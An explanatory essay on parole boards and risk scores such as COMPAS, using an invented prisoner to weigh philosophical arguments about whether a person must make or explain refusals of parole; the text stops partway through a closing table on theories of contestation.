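# Human and automated decisions in parole and other high-stakes cases, and whether a person must explain a refusal

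## How parole is refused, how risk scores work, and what a person can contribute

Parole is release from prison, under supervision, before a sentence ends. In the United States, a parole board usually grants or refuses it after reading a file and, in most states, talking to the prisoner. Many boards also consult a risk score, a number computed from facts about a prisoner that places him or her in a group with a known rate of reoffending. Courts use similar scores for bail and sentencing, and welfare agencies use them too. Because software can turn a score into a decision with no further human work, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of the decision a person must keep. Some hold that a person must make the decision, others that a person must check it or at least explain it to a prisoner who is refused parole. The answer depends largely on what a parole board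 does and what a score can add.

### From eligibility to the next date

*Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a survey for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, covered the 35 states where parole boards still have wide discretion over release. In the states with figures for 2024, Wang counted 113,553 people who had a hearing that year and were not granted parole. The latest grant rates ranged from 76% in Wyoming to 4% in South Carolina, but the comparison is rough because states count hearings differently.

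A prisoner first has to reach an eligibility date. Congress ended parole for newer federal crimes in the 1980s, but prisoners under the older law are still subject to the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Parole, Release, Supervision and Recommitment of Prisoners, Youth Offenders, and Juvenile Delinquents*. Under these rules, a prisoner typically becomes eligible after a third of the term, or after ten years of a life sentence. He applies on a form, and at least sixty days before the hearing he receives written notice of the time and place, and of his right to see the documents that the Parole Commission will consider. At the hearing, an examiner discusses with him the severity of the crime, the risk score and his conduct in prison, and a representative of his choice may make a statement. The examiner then normally discusses the recommendation and the reasons for it right away,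 and written notice of the decision follows within 21 days.

State practice varies more. Wang found that Alabama, Georgia and Texas hold no hearing that the applicant can attend; board members read the papers and deliberate among themselves. In Arkansas, one member can conduct the hearing, but parole requires five votes, so most of the members who decide may never have met the applicant.

New York gives the prisoner more. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, at least two board members conduct the interview and discuss each relevant factor with the prisoner, apart from confidential information. If they refuse, the statute on the New York State Senate's website gives them two weeks to supply written reasons, "in detail and not in conclusory terms", and they must name a date for reconsideration within 24 months. (California can make a prisoner wait up to 15 years.)

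Refusal notices can be terse. In one that the New York State courts reproduced, the board mentioned past parole violations, said it had considered the required factors, and concluded that release would tend to "deprecate the seriousness of the instant offense". In another New York case, the board noted COMPAS, a risk tool, among other things, and dismissed the prisoner's account of the killing as unbelievable. Neither passage includes anything the prisoner could do before the next hearing. The Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* found that in many New York cases the board refuses parole because of the original crime, tells the person to return in a year or two, and then refuses again for the same reason.

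### How a refusal differs from a sentence

A sentencing judge looks mainly at what the defendant did, while a parole board takes up the case years later, with the conviction settled, and in principle considers what the prisoner is likely to do next and how much he has changed. In 24 of the 35 states, according to Wang, the test for release is a reasonable probability that the applicant will obey the law, or something close to it. The Code of Federal Regulations likewise focuses interim hearings, held every 18 or 24 months, on significant developments since the first hearing.

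In practice, parole boards consider more than the risk of reoffending. All 35 states require their boards to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history, or both, and in six of them boards may also consider whether release would diminish the seriousness of the crime or undermine respect for the law. A risk score addresses only the risk of reoffending. If a board refuses parole because release would belittle a murder, data on reoffending can't prove it wrong, because the board hasn't made a forecast.

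### How a risk score works

Courts, prisons, probation services and parole boards in several states use COMPAS, the commercial tool in the New York cases. Northpointe began developing it in 1998, and it became widely known after Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing in Wisconsin. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) outlines how its violence scale is calculated. The scale uses five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work and education. The software multiplies each input by a weight, based on how strongly that input was associated with later violent offences in past data, and adds up the results. It then ranks the total against a reference population and reports a decile from 1 to 10. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

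In one of the guide's examples, a 51-year-old man is placed in decile 3 despite five past arrests for violence or weapons. His first arrest of any kind was at 33. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would be in decile 8.

An invented score makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has five items, and the prisoner, Martin Doyle, is invented too.

| Item | Points | Doyle's record | His points |
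|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 25 or over: 0; 18 to 24: 1; under 18: 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Earlier convictions | none: 0; one or two: 2; three or more: 3 | two | 2 |
| Age at the hearing | 45 or over: 0; 30 to 44: 1; under 30: 2 | 41 | 1 |
| Earlier breach of probation or parole | no: 0; yes: 2 | no | 0 |
| Disciplinary findings in the past two years | none: 0; one or more: 2 | one | 2 |
| Total | 0 to 12 | | 8 |

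Cut-offs are the scores at which a person moves from one category to the next. Here, 0 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 12 is high. Doyle is high risk by one point. If he had first been arrested a month later, after he turned 18, he would have 6 points and be medium risk. Two years without a disciplinary finding would also bring him to 6, and turning 45 would then bring him to 5. Nothing he does will make him low risk, because five of his points come from facts he can never change.

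Real scores are also sensitive to their designers' choices. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, in *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, sets the threshold for high general risk at 44 points for men and 50 for women, so a man with 45 points is high risk and a woman with 45 is medium. On the federal parole score, called the salient factor score, higher numbers mean lower risk. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) classes 8 to 10 points as a very good prognosis and 0 to 3 as a poor one. When officials revised the score's items, about 5% of a sample of 1,205 released prisoners moved into a better category, although nothing about the prisoners themselves had changed (Federal Register, 1995).

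### What "40 in 100" leaves open

Suppose the state followed people it had released with a score of 8, and 40% of them had a new conviction within three years. For someone who knows only Doyle's score, 40% is a sensible estimate of his risk and much better than a guess. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice statistics agency, tested the probation version of COMPAS and found rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low category, 32.7% in the medium and 53.8% in the high. The rate in the top decile was 64.1%, so a score of 10 is a rank and does not mean that reoffending is certain or nearly certain.

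Nobody can tell from the figure whether Doyle belongs with the 40 or with the 60. Others with 8 points can have quite different records. One might be a man of 24 with three convictions, a first arrest at 19 and a recent disciplinary finding. The score also leaves out facts, such as a serious illness or a job waiting for him, that might place Doyle in a group with a different rate. The 40% covers any new conviction, whether for shoplifting or assault. Whether 40% is too high is a question about values. If the board refuses everyone with 8 points, then out of every 100 it keeps in prison 60 people who would have had no new conviction in those three years, and it has to decide whether preventing 40 new convictions justifies that.

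Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* states that risk assessment identifies high-risk groups and does not predict what an individual will do. This is a reasonable warning against false certainty, but it is less help to a parole board, which must decide about one person. If the board uses the group's reoffending rate to refuse parole, it has made a prediction about that person.

### False positives and false negatives

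*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes how many such systems compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. This produces two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person classed as a future reoffender who would not have reoffended, and a false negative is a person classed as safe who does reoffend. Suppose the state releases 1,000 prisoners regardless of their scores, follows them for three years, and treats a score of 8 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

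| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 140 | 110 (false positives) | 250 |
| 7 or less | 160 (false negatives) | 590 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The same 110 people give two different error rates, because they are 44% of everyone above the line and about 16% of everyone who stayed out of trouble. Writers on the subject quote both rates, so a reader has to check which one a given figure is.

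Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If 100 of the 1,000 people scored exactly 8 points, and 40 of those reoffended, raising the cut-off to 9 would reduce false positives from 110 to 50 and increase false negatives from 160 to 200. Doyle, who scored 8, would no longer be classed as high risk.

ProPublica (2016), a non-profit newsroom, described a false positive in the case of Brisha Borden, who was rated high risk after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, but who did not reoffend. It also found that the formula wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. These errors were discovered because the defendants were free. If Borden had been a prisoner and the board had refused her parole, she could not have shown that the rating was wrong, whereas crimes committed by people the board releases do become known and are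 sometimes front-page news.

### Three places for the score

A risk score may be only advisory, and the weight of that advice varies by state. In New York, as a state court summarised the rule, the score guides the board, but a board that departs from it when refusing parole must name the scale in question and give an individual reason. Wang found that boards in Alabama and West Virginia granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended, in every month of the year she examined. By contrast, Hawaii's board must release a prisoner whom an assessment rates as low risk unless he meets certain criteria or the board shows good cause.

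A score may instead control access to the hearing. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) presented Louisiana's TIGER score as a guide to parole decisions, but a 2024 law made a low score a condition of getting a hearing.

In the remaining arrangement, the system decides. If a statute kept everyone with 8 or more points in prison, Doyle would be refused parole as soon as a clerk entered five facts. Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's output from the consequential decision, which a person usually makes after consulting it, but under this statute the output would determine the decision. The same happens when a cut-off bars a prisoner from a hearing. He stays in prison without anyone having judged his case on its merits, so for him the bar is an automated refusal, even if a human board hears everyone else.

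### Four jobs for a person

"A human in the process" can mean someone who decides, someone who reviews what a system has scored or decided, someone who explains the outcome to the prisoner, or someone who hears an appeal. A process can easily have a person in one of these roles but not in the others.

The one who explains a decision need not be the one who made it. An officer might read out to Doyle a refusal that software produced. If the officer cannot say why an arrest at 17 counts for three points, and does not answer for the decision, he is only passing it on. Or two board members might vote to refuse Doyle, then sign a page of reasons that a language model drafted from the file. People made that decision, but the page may list considerations that neither of them had in mind. Even without software, the federal rules separate the two jobs. An examiner discusses the reasons with the prisoner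 and recommends a decision, but a commissioner makes it.

Review requires a person who has the power to change the outcome, but that person need not decide every case. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the computer does not account for, and encourages them to override it and record why. In Doyle's case, a reviewer might ask what the disciplinary finding was for. The score adds the same two points for a hidden mobile phone as for a stabbing, but a person can distinguish between them. This may not help the prisoner. Wang notes that the California commissioners who refused parole to the Menendez brothers gave illicit phone use as a major reason.

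An appeal differs from a review because the prisoner starts it, by disputing a decision that a person or software has already made. Under the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, an appeals unit writes findings and a recommendation, and three board members then decide the case. They could do the same if software had issued the first refusal. An appeal sometimes achieves little. In *Matter of Copeland v Towns* (2025), the New York State courts described a man whom the board first refused parole in 2012. It refused him again in November 2022, and he won his administrative appeal because the board had not explained why it departed from his low COMPAS scores. At a new hearing in September 2023, the board refused him once more and set a hold of 24 months from the earlier hearing, instead of the original 18.

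## Moral arguments that a person must make the decision

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that a person should decide even if software would decide just as well. This claim is stronger than many complaints about automated parole, which are about bad software. If a score uses false records, or wrongly marks black prisoners as dangerous more often than white ones, the state can correct it or drop it. Improving the software would not resolve the stronger objection, so the fair way to test the arguments for it is on a case in which the software has no such faults.

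### An equally accurate machine

Suppose Martin Doyle's state could leave parole decisions to either its board or software, and that the two are equally accurate. Out of every 1,000 prisoners, each would refuse 110 who would not have reoffended and release 160 who would reoffend. They might make these mistakes about different people, so suppose also that both would refuse Doyle. If he still has a complaint against the software that he would not have against the board, it cannot be about the result.

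No one could confirm this about a real board, because no one can observe whether prisoners who stay in prison would have reoffended if released. "Accurate" also applies only to the forecast. For a refusal on the ground that release would belittle the crime, we suppose only that the software reaches the verdict the board would have reached. The exercise helps separate arguments for a human decision that depend on how well people and software perform from those that do not. An argument that depends on performance may be a good reason to keep a board, but only while the evidence supports it.

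Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes the view of Eugene Volokh, a law professor who would say that Doyle has no complaint. Volokh would let software replace judges if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. He reasons that people value a judge's oath and sense of responsibility because these lead to fair and sound results, so nothing of value is missing if software gets results at least as good with less cost and delay. In his words, "what matters is the result, not the process". A panel could use this test on the legal part of a parole decision, such as whether a refusal fits the statute. The test would not work for the forecast, because a prediction can persuade every expert and still be wrong.

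Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, replies that people have reason to care how a decision is made. Someone looking for a spouse has reason to make the choice himself, even if a kind parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The example shows that a process can matter apart from its result, but it helps Doyle less, because someone or something else decides about him either way. He needs an argument that being judged by a person is worth something to the person judged.

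### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas confines his own argument to software that would replace appeal judges, and he picks the ground most favourable to the software. He takes the rule of law in a narrow sense: laws should be public, clear and stable, among other things, and officials should do what the announced law says. Software might be better at this than people, who get tired and are sometimes prejudiced or corrupt. His argument that something would still be missing goes roughly like this:

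1. The main purpose of the rule of law is to respect people's rational autonomy, which is their capacity to step back from habit and desire, weigh reasons and act on them.
2. Officials fully respect that capacity only if they use it themselves, by committing themselves to the law and standing behind the decisions they make under it.
3. Software cannot commit itself to anything.
4. Therefore a decision by software, even one that matches the law, lacks part of what makes the rule of law valuable.

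Tasioulas calls the missing part answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to this decision as the one it calls for. A litigant who loses may think the judge is badly wrong and still value her taking responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas agrees that the people who design software and choose to use it answer for it too, but he thinks the relationship is different. The designers answer in a diffuse way to everyone the system affects, often for results they did not foresee, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. If a statute kept everyone with 8 points in prison, legislators would answer to voters for the rule, but nobody could answer to Doyle for refusing him, because nobody would have made that decision.

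This complaint passes the test because it doesn't concern the result. It is less clear how much weight it deserves. Tasioulas mentions a psychologist, Mandeep Dhami, who says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm, and preferring something doesn't prove that it is valuable. Tasioulas treats the offenders' preference as a sign of a real value but leaves open how much accuracy would be worth giving up for it. When accuracy is equal, even a small value would be enough to favour the board, provided that the board has no drawbacks of its own.

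He also values what he calls reciprocity. Citizens guide their conduct and officials guide their decisions by the same law, and each side recognises the other as able to reason. He illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor prescribes without explaining or listening, while the free doctor questions the patient, learns from him and persuades him. A trial can resemble the free doctor's practice because the defendant argues that his conduct was lawful, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered the argument.

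Parole resembles it less, because although Doyle could have obeyed the law he was convicted of breaking, no rule warned him at 17 that an arrest would count three points against him at a hearing 24 years later. A human board need not be any more predictable, since it may find at any hearing that release would belittle the crime, and a prisoner cannot plan around that. Doyle can at least see from a published score that two years without a disciplinary finding will bring him down to 6. Boards that decide from papers alone, as in Georgia and Texas, also behave much like the slave doctor, although their members are human. Reciprocity is therefore a strong reason to give prisoners a real hearing, but a weak reason to prefer a human board to a score when the board does not hold one.

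Tasioulas accepts that real judges often fall short, but argues that something better is always possible with a human judge, which allows a kind of hope that makes no sense with software. For a prisoner in Georgia, this is the hope that the state will one day change its procedure.

### Bearing the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), starts from the person affected. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone as a person, whatever their merits. A prisoner with a terrible record has as strong a claim to it as anyone else. Her argument has three premises:

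1. Anyone who makes a life-changing decision about another person owes that person recognition respect.
2. This respect requires someone to take the decision on as his or her own, aware of what it will mean for that particular life.
3. Software cannot do this, and an official who merely reports its output does not do it.

It follows that a person must make the decision. Susienka calls this person's role "bearing the moral weight". She distinguishes it from accountability for mistakes because she thinks the loss remains even when the decision is correct. Doyle would complain that he got another two years in prison without anyone having to face what that would mean for him.

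Susienka argues that software does not recognize people as equals merely by treating them alike, because recognition requires one person to see another as an equal in a vulnerable position. She does not think the partial independence of newer AI systems changes this. They pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but they lack self-consciousness and share no human vulnerability, and she sees no reason to expect them to take moral responsibility. Even if AI systems did take it, she adds, people would still have to ask whether they may hand over duties they owe to one another.

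Susienka's conclusion would be easier to accept if boards reliably did what she describes. Having people decide makes it possible for someone to bear the weight of the decision, but does not ensure that anyone will. By her own account, recognition respect is missing when people share that weight so thinly that nobody feels it. This could easily happen in Arkansas, where parole takes five votes and most of the voters may never have met the applicant.

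Her argument also allows some use of software. A board member could read its recommendation, think about Doyle, and adopt the refusal as her own. Susienka doubts that this would protect him, because officials under pressure to conform would rarely overrule the system. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", who are there mainly to absorb the blame. Studies of overrides can test whether officials behave as Susienka predicts.

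Susienka also argues that making hard decisions exercises people's moral capacities and their sense of responsibility for their society, and she fears that both will wither if they hand such decisions over. This may be a good reason for a society to keep human boards, but Doyle cannot complain on this ground, because the board does not owe it to him to keep its own judgment in practice. Susienka says she would not stop people from having an AI judge if they want one, for instance because officials have treated them with prejudice. So if Doyle asked for the software, respect for him would not be a reason to insist on the board.

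### A judge who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a liberal democracy, those who judge should themselves be vulnerable to the process and its effects. On this view, software should not send anyone to prison or keep anyone there, because it cannot be imprisoned itself. Frank Pasquale reviewed their article in 2019 for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work.

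The argument that the person judging should be someone who could also be judged rests on two reasons. The first is that people who could face the same judgment are more likely to take it seriously, an empirical claim that might be false. The second is that reversible roles have value even if they don't improve accuracy. Both judge and prisoner can say that citizens run this process and impose its limits on themselves, and that the two of them just happen to be in these roles today. Only the second reason still holds if automated decisions are as accurate as human ones.

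The argument fits juries best, because jurors are ordinary citizens. Parole board members are officials, and although they could in principle commit a crime and come up for parole, Doyle is unlikely ever to sit on the board. If being liable to the same judgment in principle is enough, an automated rule may also meet the requirement, because the legislators who enacted it would be subject to it if they went to prison. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the person applying the rule must be open to judgment, not just the legislators who enacted it. But this answer assumes the point in dispute, so a defender of the software has no reason to accept it.

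### Being judged as an individual

Another common objection is that using a score means judging Doyle by what other people did. "I deserve a judgment about my case," Susienka writes, "not a report about people like me". According to this argument, a score cannot justly decide Doyle's case because justice requires a decision based on his own circumstances, and a score only places him in a group.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Huq objects that designers can give software all the relevant information about a person that is reasonably available, and that human judgment relies on generalisations too. For example, a parole board member who believes that men with jobs waiting tend to stay out of trouble learned this from other men's cases. Huq also points out that governments use population-wide evidence to justify requiring seat belts and vaccinations, and he sees no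 obvious reason why such evidence should not be good enough for predictions such as those in bail and parole.

The seat-belt comparison is weaker than it looks, because a seat-belt law places the same small burden on everyone and protects the people who bear it, while a parole refusal places a very heavy burden on one man to protect others. Statistics may be good enough evidence for both, but Doyle can reasonably ask for a stronger justification than a driver can.

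Huq does accept that statistics are less suitable for establishing what someone did. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because she sees it. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend has reason to worry about her eyesight, because only her belief depended on the screen's actual color. On this account, if courts punished people because people like them are usually guilty, punishment would not deter anyone, because behaving well would not protect them from it.

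This distinguishes a trial from a parole hearing. A trial establishes a past act, so the court needs evidence about this defendant, whereas a forecast can only draw on what has happened in other cases. But parole also involves past acts. Two of Doyle's 8 points come from a disciplinary finding, and if he denies that the phone was his, the share of prisoners who hide phones cannot show whether it was. Someone has to examine the evidence about him before the software adds up the points.

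If the board talks to each prisoner individually and its forecasts are still no better than the software's, the conversations have not improved the forecasts overall. They may correct some errors and introduce others. Doyle might still value being heard, but for the sort of reason that Tasioulas and Susienka give, not because it makes the prediction more just.

### Freedom from an official's will

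So far the board has looked at worst unnecessary. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that human discretion is itself a wrong to the people subject to it. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with his choices. The slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because it is the master who decides whether to. Their argument for automation is short:

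1. People are dominated when their choices depend on the uncontrolled will of another agent.
2. Officials with discretion have some of this power, even in a democracy.
3. Software has no will, and it leaves no room for discretion in applying a rule.
4. Therefore replacing official discretion with software can make people freer.

The argument passes the equal-accuracy test as easily as the arguments for a board do, and Doyle's situation shows its appeal. He has to seem sorry to a board, but not so sorry that he seems to be acting. One New York board dismissed a prisoner's account of a killing as unbelievable. If software decides, Doyle has no one to please. Pettit himself thinks discretion is acceptable if people can contest the decision, have good grounds to trust the official, and share control over the law. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even where citizens have approved the standard of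 "reasonable suspicion" for police searches, a person searched without consent is still subject to the officer's will.

Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if the software only carries out its designer's will, as a critic may say, a general rule fixed in advance is already better than a fresh decision in each case, because people know what to expect and need not try to please the decision-maker. They also set three conditions: elected representatives or their delegates should adopt the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept as relevant. Some parole scores would be hard to reconcile with the last condition, since many people would not accept that an arrest at 17 should count against a man of 41.

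A more awkward problem is that an automatic rule may only move discretion from the parole board to prison officers. Without the disciplinary finding Doyle would have 6 points, so under such a rule his release may depend on whether one officer decided to report him. That officer would have more power over him than before, because a board could at least ask whether the report was fair. To free prisoners from personal power, a state would have to control how officers produce the facts the software uses, as well as how the software adds them up.

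Sparks and Jayaram also acknowledge that many people would feel uneasy about a system that could send them to jail. They suggest that freedom and equality may depend partly on having valuable relationships with those in power, as well as on not having bad ones. This brings their view closer to Tasioulas's and leaves open how much of the freedom Doyle has when facing the software is a gain.

### Noise and justified departures

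A parole board usually has several members or panels, who may disagree. Tasioulas discusses work by Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on this problem. Sunstein calls such unwanted variation noise, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A judge may decide differently after his football team loses, some judges are harsher than others in general, and some are harsh only towards particular groups. The three writers cite the American asylum system, where officials assigned applications to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%.

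Software gives the same answer to the same facts as long as its code does not change. Sunstein concludes that it removes one form of unequal treatment, though he concedes that it can be consistently wrong. The argument applies even if the software and the parole board are equally accurate overall. The board could make as many errors as the software while its panels differed sharply, and prisoners with the same record would then go home or stay in prison depending on which panel heard their case.

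Doyle may not mind that panels differ. If the software is certain to refuse him and half the panels would release him, he has a better chance with the board. But a man with the same record who draws a harsh panel, and then learns that his cellmate drew a lenient one, has a complaint. Tasioulas notes that people disagree about whether this is a wrong when the law permits both results. Parole law often does, because statutes give boards so much discretion.

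Tasioulas's main reply is that a departure from a rule is not noise if there is a good reason for it. Lawyers have long used the word "equity" for setting a rule aside when it would cause an injustice its drafters did not foresee. Suppose Doyle got his finding for a phone and another prisoner with 8 points got his for a stabbing. A board that releases Doyle and keeps the other man in prison has a reason for treating them differently. Tasioulas adds that leniency can be part of the law, as when sentencing guidelines count an offender's repentance in his favour. The case for allowing departures therefore depends on whether there are good reasons for them and whether officials reliably notice those reasons.

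The reply is sound, but it does not explain the asylum figures. When officials assign many cases at random, each judge should receive about the same mix, so good reasons for leniency should turn up about equally often and cannot account for a gap between 5% and 88%. A state that wants to defend its parole board on Tasioulas's grounds could run a similar check by assigning cases to panels at random and comparing the panels' grant rates. If the rates differ widely, much of the difference is noise.

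### Public control over punishment

One could argue from a principle of meaningful public control that people should go on passing sentences. The argument is that the state punishes in its citizens' name, so citizens must be able to judge and change how severely it punishes, and they can do this properly only if people keep applying the law to particular offenders and seeing how it affects them. Susienka supports a version of this argument with the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's remark that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Tasioulas adds that people who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to criticise the software that decides them.

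The public does not obviously have more control over a board than over a scoring system. If a legislature debated whether to refuse parole at 8 points or at 9, it would be deciding openly whether to keep in prison 60 more people who would not reoffend in order to prevent 40 others from reoffending. A board makes the same trade-off in private, case by case, and its members may never put it into words. Huq observes that a political system can leave room for revising its rules elsewhere, without a person deciding every case. The public loses control, though, if a company keeps the weights secret or if nobody outside the agency knows that the cut-off has changed.

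The principle applies only partly to parole. A sentence sets how much punishment an offender deserves, and people naturally want citizens or their judges to answer for that. When a board considers only the risk of reoffending, the public must decide how much risk to accept, and a cut-off can settle that. But when a board refuses parole because the crime was serious, it is in effect reconsidering the punishment, so the argument about sentencing applies in full.

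### A right to better software

Huq makes the most thorough case against a general right to a human decision. (Susienka cites him as an advocate of such a right, but he opposes it.) He argues that a right to some human involvement would add nothing, because people already choose the data, design and purpose of every automated system. The right must therefore mean that a person decides after the software has classified someone.

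Huq then denies that a human decision is necessarily more respectful. A prisoner or welfare claimant may have to watch a powerful stranger review their failings and judge them in minutes, perhaps with dislike. An impersonal system might spare them that. Huq suspects that the wish for a human official may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which later generations may not share. He also argues that because nobody is entitled to mercy, the hope for it cannot support a right to a human decision.

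Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that review helped her, but he asks what would happen if everyone had the same right. People whom the software had classified correctly would appeal as well, and some would succeed. Those with money or education would probably appeal more often than those with the best cases. Each mistaken reversal does harm, which in a bail case may be a violent crime. He thinks reviewers would often add more errors than they removed, and that the money for reviews would do more good if agencies spent it on testing and correcting the system for everyone. He therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from software that does not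 rely on flawed data, meets the usual standards of performance, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Much of this depends on people being less accurate than software. If the two are equally accurate, leaving the decision to the board adds no errors, and Huq has to rely on his doubt that a human decision is worth anything in itself. Tasioulas and Susienka give reasons to think that it is. Tasioulas explains what he means by rational autonomy and why judges need it, so Huq's complaint that writers use words such as "dignity" and "autonomy" without a theory behind them does not apply to him. Better calibration alone would not help someone like Taylor either. A system with excellent error rates can still hold a false record about her, and she needs a way to get that record corrected this month.

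Huq also limits his own argument. He counts parole among predictive decisions, but he says that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative element. Parole boards consider more than risk, so by Huq's standard a person should make the moral part of the judgment. Software could estimate the risk, and a board could decide whether the crime still justifies prison.

If a statute made risk the only question and fixed the cut-off, a person would have less to judge. Doyle would still have Tasioulas's reason to want someone who answers to him for the refusal, and Susienka's reason to want someone who has faced what the refusal means for his life. One official could meet both demands by considering his case and taking responsibility for the result, without making her own forecast. She would need the power to release him, because otherwise she would only be delivering the software's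 decision.

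## Moral arguments that a person must explain a refusal

Deciding on a refusal and explaining it are separate duties. Juries decide without explaining, and software could decide while a person explained. Suppose software decides whether to release Doyle, and an official who has read his file can only tell him why he is staying in prison. The arguments for a human decision imply that her role is too small, but the state may still owe him her explanation. Most of the moral arguments show that Doyle should get an explanation, but far fewer show that a person must give it.

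### What an explanation is for

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) distinguish explaining a decision, which means naming the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which means showing why it was right. "Doyle has 8 points and the cut-off is 8" explains an automated refusal, but Doyle can still ask why 8 points should keep anyone in prison. Only a justification, such as the danger that people with his score pose to the public, answers that question.

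An explanation lets Doyle correct mistakes. If the notice lists his points, he can see that two of them come from a disciplinary finding over a phone, and object that the phone belonged to his cellmate. He couldn't do this if the notice contained only the word "refused". The list also shows him that he needs to avoid another disciplinary finding before his next hearing. An explanation helps prisoners plan too, even those who can't improve their chances because all their points come from their distant past. They can at least stop arranging their lives around being released.

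A prisoner who is refused parole may have a claim to reasons even when he can do nothing with them. Giving him reasons treats him as someone who can weigh them and judge whether the refusal is fair, while an order without reasons only requires him to stay in prison.

Having to give reasons also affects the official who gives them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that people who know they will have to defend a decision take more care over it and lean towards one they can defend. This restraint works before any refusal, so it protects even prisoners who throw their notices away. But it depends on the reasons being hard to write. A New York board can say of almost any serious crime that release would "deprecate" it, so having to give that reason can do little to restrain the board.

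### Acting on a refusal and understanding it

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and his mother Carmen wanted him to move in with her. The manager of her building screened him with CrimSAFE, a commercial product that checks tenants' criminal records. The result showed a disqualifying record but no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager turned him down and could not have told his mother why.

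Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, argue that Carmen Arroyo suffered a wrong beyond the loss of a home for her son, because she could neither contest the refusal nor make sense of it. They connect these complaints to two abilities. Practical agency is the ability to act effectively on one's own values. Cognitive agency is the ability to work out for oneself what to believe and feel about one's situation. A person has a claim to information on grounds of practical agency when four conditions hold:

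1. The information would help her to act.
2. She needs that help because the system has restricted what she can do.
3. The system bears heavily on an important part of her life.
4. The information would let her correct or soften its effects.

The claim is stronger if the system purports to judge her on things she is responsible for, and if it makes errors. Rubel and colleagues add a claim to have false information corrected, because knowing about an error may not be enough. A background check mistook Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, for someone else. She found wrong reports about her at at least ten other companies, one of which had a policy of never changing its records.

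Rubel and colleagues argue that cognitive agency, a person's ability to understand her own life, gives her a claim to an explanation whenever the stakes are high, even if she can't act on it. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that a well-meant lie can wrong someone even if it doesn't change what he does, because it prevents him from understanding his own life. They think withholding information can wrong someone in the same way.

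Doyle's score shows how much the two claims can differ. One popular form of explanation, the counterfactual, names a small change that would have produced a different result. Doyle's score has at least two counterfactuals. He would be medium risk if he had no disciplinary finding, or if his first arrest had come a month later. He can dispute the finding or wait until it no longer counts. He can't do anything about the date of his arrest, but he would learn that one month of his boyhood separates high risk from medium, and he may reasonably resent that. If the software reports only one counterfactual, its designers are choosing which of these he learns.

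Critics can object that such principles would oblige everyone who uses an algorithm to explain it to everyone it affects. Rubel and colleagues reply that claims to an explanation can be outweighed, and that they cover only important parts of a person's life, which includes prison but not music recommendations. It is harder to say when an explanation is sufficient. Rubel and colleagues say that Eric Loomis, whose Wisconsin sentencing involved COMPAS, should learn how well the tool predicts and which factors led to his sentence. Yet they conclude that the courts respected his cognitive agency, because the trial court gave its own reasons for the sentence. A court can give good reasons of its own without telling the defendant how much the score influenced it.

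These are all claims to information, which a well-written letter can supply. So although Rubel and colleagues give strong grounds for telling Doyle why he is still in prison, they give little reason for a person to deliver the explanation.

### What a prisoner needs in order to object

A prisoner may want to dispute the facts behind a refusal, the rule, or the way officials applied the rule. Philosophers call this contestation, and it requires particular kinds of information. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) compares four theories of why contestation matters, using AI systems that assist judges as its example. The theories lead to different standards for an explanation.

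| Theory | Why contestation matters | What the explanation must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It reduces costly errors | Useful for finding errors, and worth its price |
| Dworkin's | A wrong decision is an injustice to the person, whatever society gains | Good enough to expose errors in this case, without making decisions less accurate |
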